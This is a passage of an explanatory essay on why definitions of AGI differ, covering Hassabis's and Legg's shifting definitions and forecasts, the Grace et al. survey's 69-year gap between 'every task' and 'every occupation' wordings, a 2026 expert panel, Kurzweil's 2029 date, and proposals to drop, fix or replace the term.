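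It is hard to tell whether Hassabis has changed his definition of AGI. At Davos he said that systems were nowhere near AGI, however many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems they solved. He said an AGI would have to produce a breakthrough conjecture, a new theory of physics or a new kind of art. This didn't necessarily raise the bar, since his definition had long covered the full human range. But he also said that an AGI would need "physical intelligence" like that of elite athletes. A month later in New Delhi, he gave a definition that covered only cognitive abilities and said it had never changed. He may have been speaking loosely, but a machine that equalled the greatest scientists and artists and lacked athletic ability would be AGI by the New Delhi definition and not by the Davos one.

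### What the definers stand to gain

The people who define AGI often stand to gain from how they define it. OpenAI could once have changed Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, and a company that claims to have passed AGI can raise money for superintelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares this with a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The standard may be good, but the public has reason to ask who wrote it, who benefits, who decides whether a product meets it, whether anyone can appeal, and who can change it.

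People also have motives other than money for how they talk about AGI. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Sceptics can also choose a definition that suits them. Marcus endorses the demanding one that Hassabis gave at Davos, and uses it to argue that AGI won't arrive this decade.

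Interests explain which definition a company picks, and why it might leave the details vague, better than they explain why there are so many definitions. People with little to gain also disagree, which suggests that interests are not the main cause. Legg and Hutter published their measure three years before DeepMind existed, and it has almost nothing in common with the definition that Chen and colleagues defended in *Nature*.

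### Two questions, 69 years apart

The best evidence of how much wording matters comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at everything, but they gave different respondents one of two versions of the question.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
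| What must be feasible | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Number of respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

In both versions, Grace and colleagues asked what would be possible, not what employers would adopt, and told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves to get the dates in the table.

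The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every occupation better too, so the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may see difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some people counted physical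 work only when they thought about occupations, or ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would adopt the machines. The concrete examples probably had a large effect, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

The way the question was asked changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Much of the disagreement between published dates may therefore be unrelated to what people think AGI is.

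AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining answers to the tasks and occupations questions into one range, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Giving this range is more honest than quoting 2047 alone, but it combines two sets of answers that can't both be right.

The same survey contained predictions about specific tasks, which are easier to check. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That was three years later than their date for machines beating people at every task, including mathematics. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in less than three years. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at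 Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checkable proof of more than 17 million lines. The 2023 dates are therefore poor guides to what AI researchers would say now.

### Newer forecasts, and Kurzweil's 2029

In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting events) answered a more precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also had to predict when most of its members would agree that such a system existed.

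The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both years assume that it happens, so neither marks a 50 per cent chance overall. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent.

Legg's estimate is far earlier. In September 2026 he said it was premature to claim that AGI had arrived, and he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November he had raised his estimate to a 65 per cent chance before 2028, Inc. Russia reports. In December 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, but by October 2026 he had brought his forecast forward to 2028 or 2029, Tom's Guide reports.

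| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines beat workers at every task, manual ones included | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI beats top-tenth professionals at nearly all desk work, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the mental tasks that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities, and perhaps physical ones | 2028 or 2029 |
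| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes a long Turing test | By the end of 2029 |

None of these forecasts can confirm or refute Kurzweil's date, because his machine only has to talk like an average educated person. It needn't fix a pipe, work cheaply or match a top lawyer. Even if the researchers were right about 2047, he could easily be right about 2029. Legg's forecast is the closest to his because it also uses ordinary people as the standard. But unlike Kurzweil's machine, Legg's has to remember things after a conversation ends and doesn't have to pretend to be human, so either man could be right while the other was wrong.

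Definitions don't explain all the differences, though. Legg's figures put full AGI in the early 2030s, and full AGI is at least as demanding in most respects as the panel's milestone. Even if he and the median expert used the same definition, they would still be more than fifteen years apart. It is also unclear why the 2026 panel, after three years of rapid progress, gave a later date for desk work than the 2023 researchers gave for all work. The two groups had different members and answered different questions, so nobody can say how much of the gap is real disagreement.

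### Drop the word, define it or list the abilities?

Some people would drop the term. In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's goal, partly because the term creates an illusion of agreement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued that AGI isn't a milestone, since no single level of ability would transform the economy overnight. Altman has said the term isn't very useful, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI".

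LeCun has promoted two replacements for the term AGI. At Meta he used "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, which he pronounced like the French word for "friend", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The second is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which Goldfeder and colleagues define as intelligence that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and can also do tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. The emphasis on learning is sensible, but the definition doesn't settle which tasks are important or which people the system has to outperform. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter has much the same gaps, so a new name wouldn't have ended the argument.

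A second remedy is to keep the word but fix its meaning before testing anything. Institutions do this even with concepts that people will always dispute. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) gives the example of "competence" in medical education, which an accreditation body has to define although teachers rarely agree about it. The Decoder reports that Legg would turn his search for tasks that a system fails into a formal procedure. Once a system had passed the tests for minimal AGI, teams with full access to its inner workings would spend months looking for weaknesses, and it would qualify if they found none.

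The right definition depends on what it is for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a rule meant to trigger safety measures should act early and accept some false alarms, while a rule that decides a contract should not. The paper also scores the main definitions on whether they are testable, broad, clear about autonomy, clear about what AI is being compared with, and stable over time. No definition gets the top mark on all five criteria. The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Chollet each get it on three, and OpenAI's gets a middling mark on all five. One author did all the scoring, so the exact marks deserve little weight, but they suggest that some definitions are much closer to being usable than others.

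The third remedy is to stop asking about AGI and report particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This showed that progress was ahead of schedule, without requiring a definition of intelligence. This approach is usually best for laws, contracts and safety rules, because the people bound by them can find out how the rules apply to them.

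A list of abilities can't entirely replace the term "AGI". Someone choosing a career, or a government planning for mass unemployment, wants to know whether machines will be able to do almost everything people can. They can't tell from a hundred separate scores, because the tasks missing from the list may be the ones that keep people in work. "AGI" is shorthand for that question, and most people understand it well enough to agree that a calculator isn't AGI and that a machine able to do every job would be. The term also gives researchers a reason to look for what their systems lack. A company that aims only to raise its scores on known tests has less reason to care whether its model can remember what happened last week.

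Moving on to "superintelligence", as Altman wishes to do, would only postpone the difficulty of agreeing on a definition. Superintelligence means intelligence far above that of the best people in nearly every field, so someone would still have to decide which fields count, how to measure performance in them, and how far above the best people a system must be.
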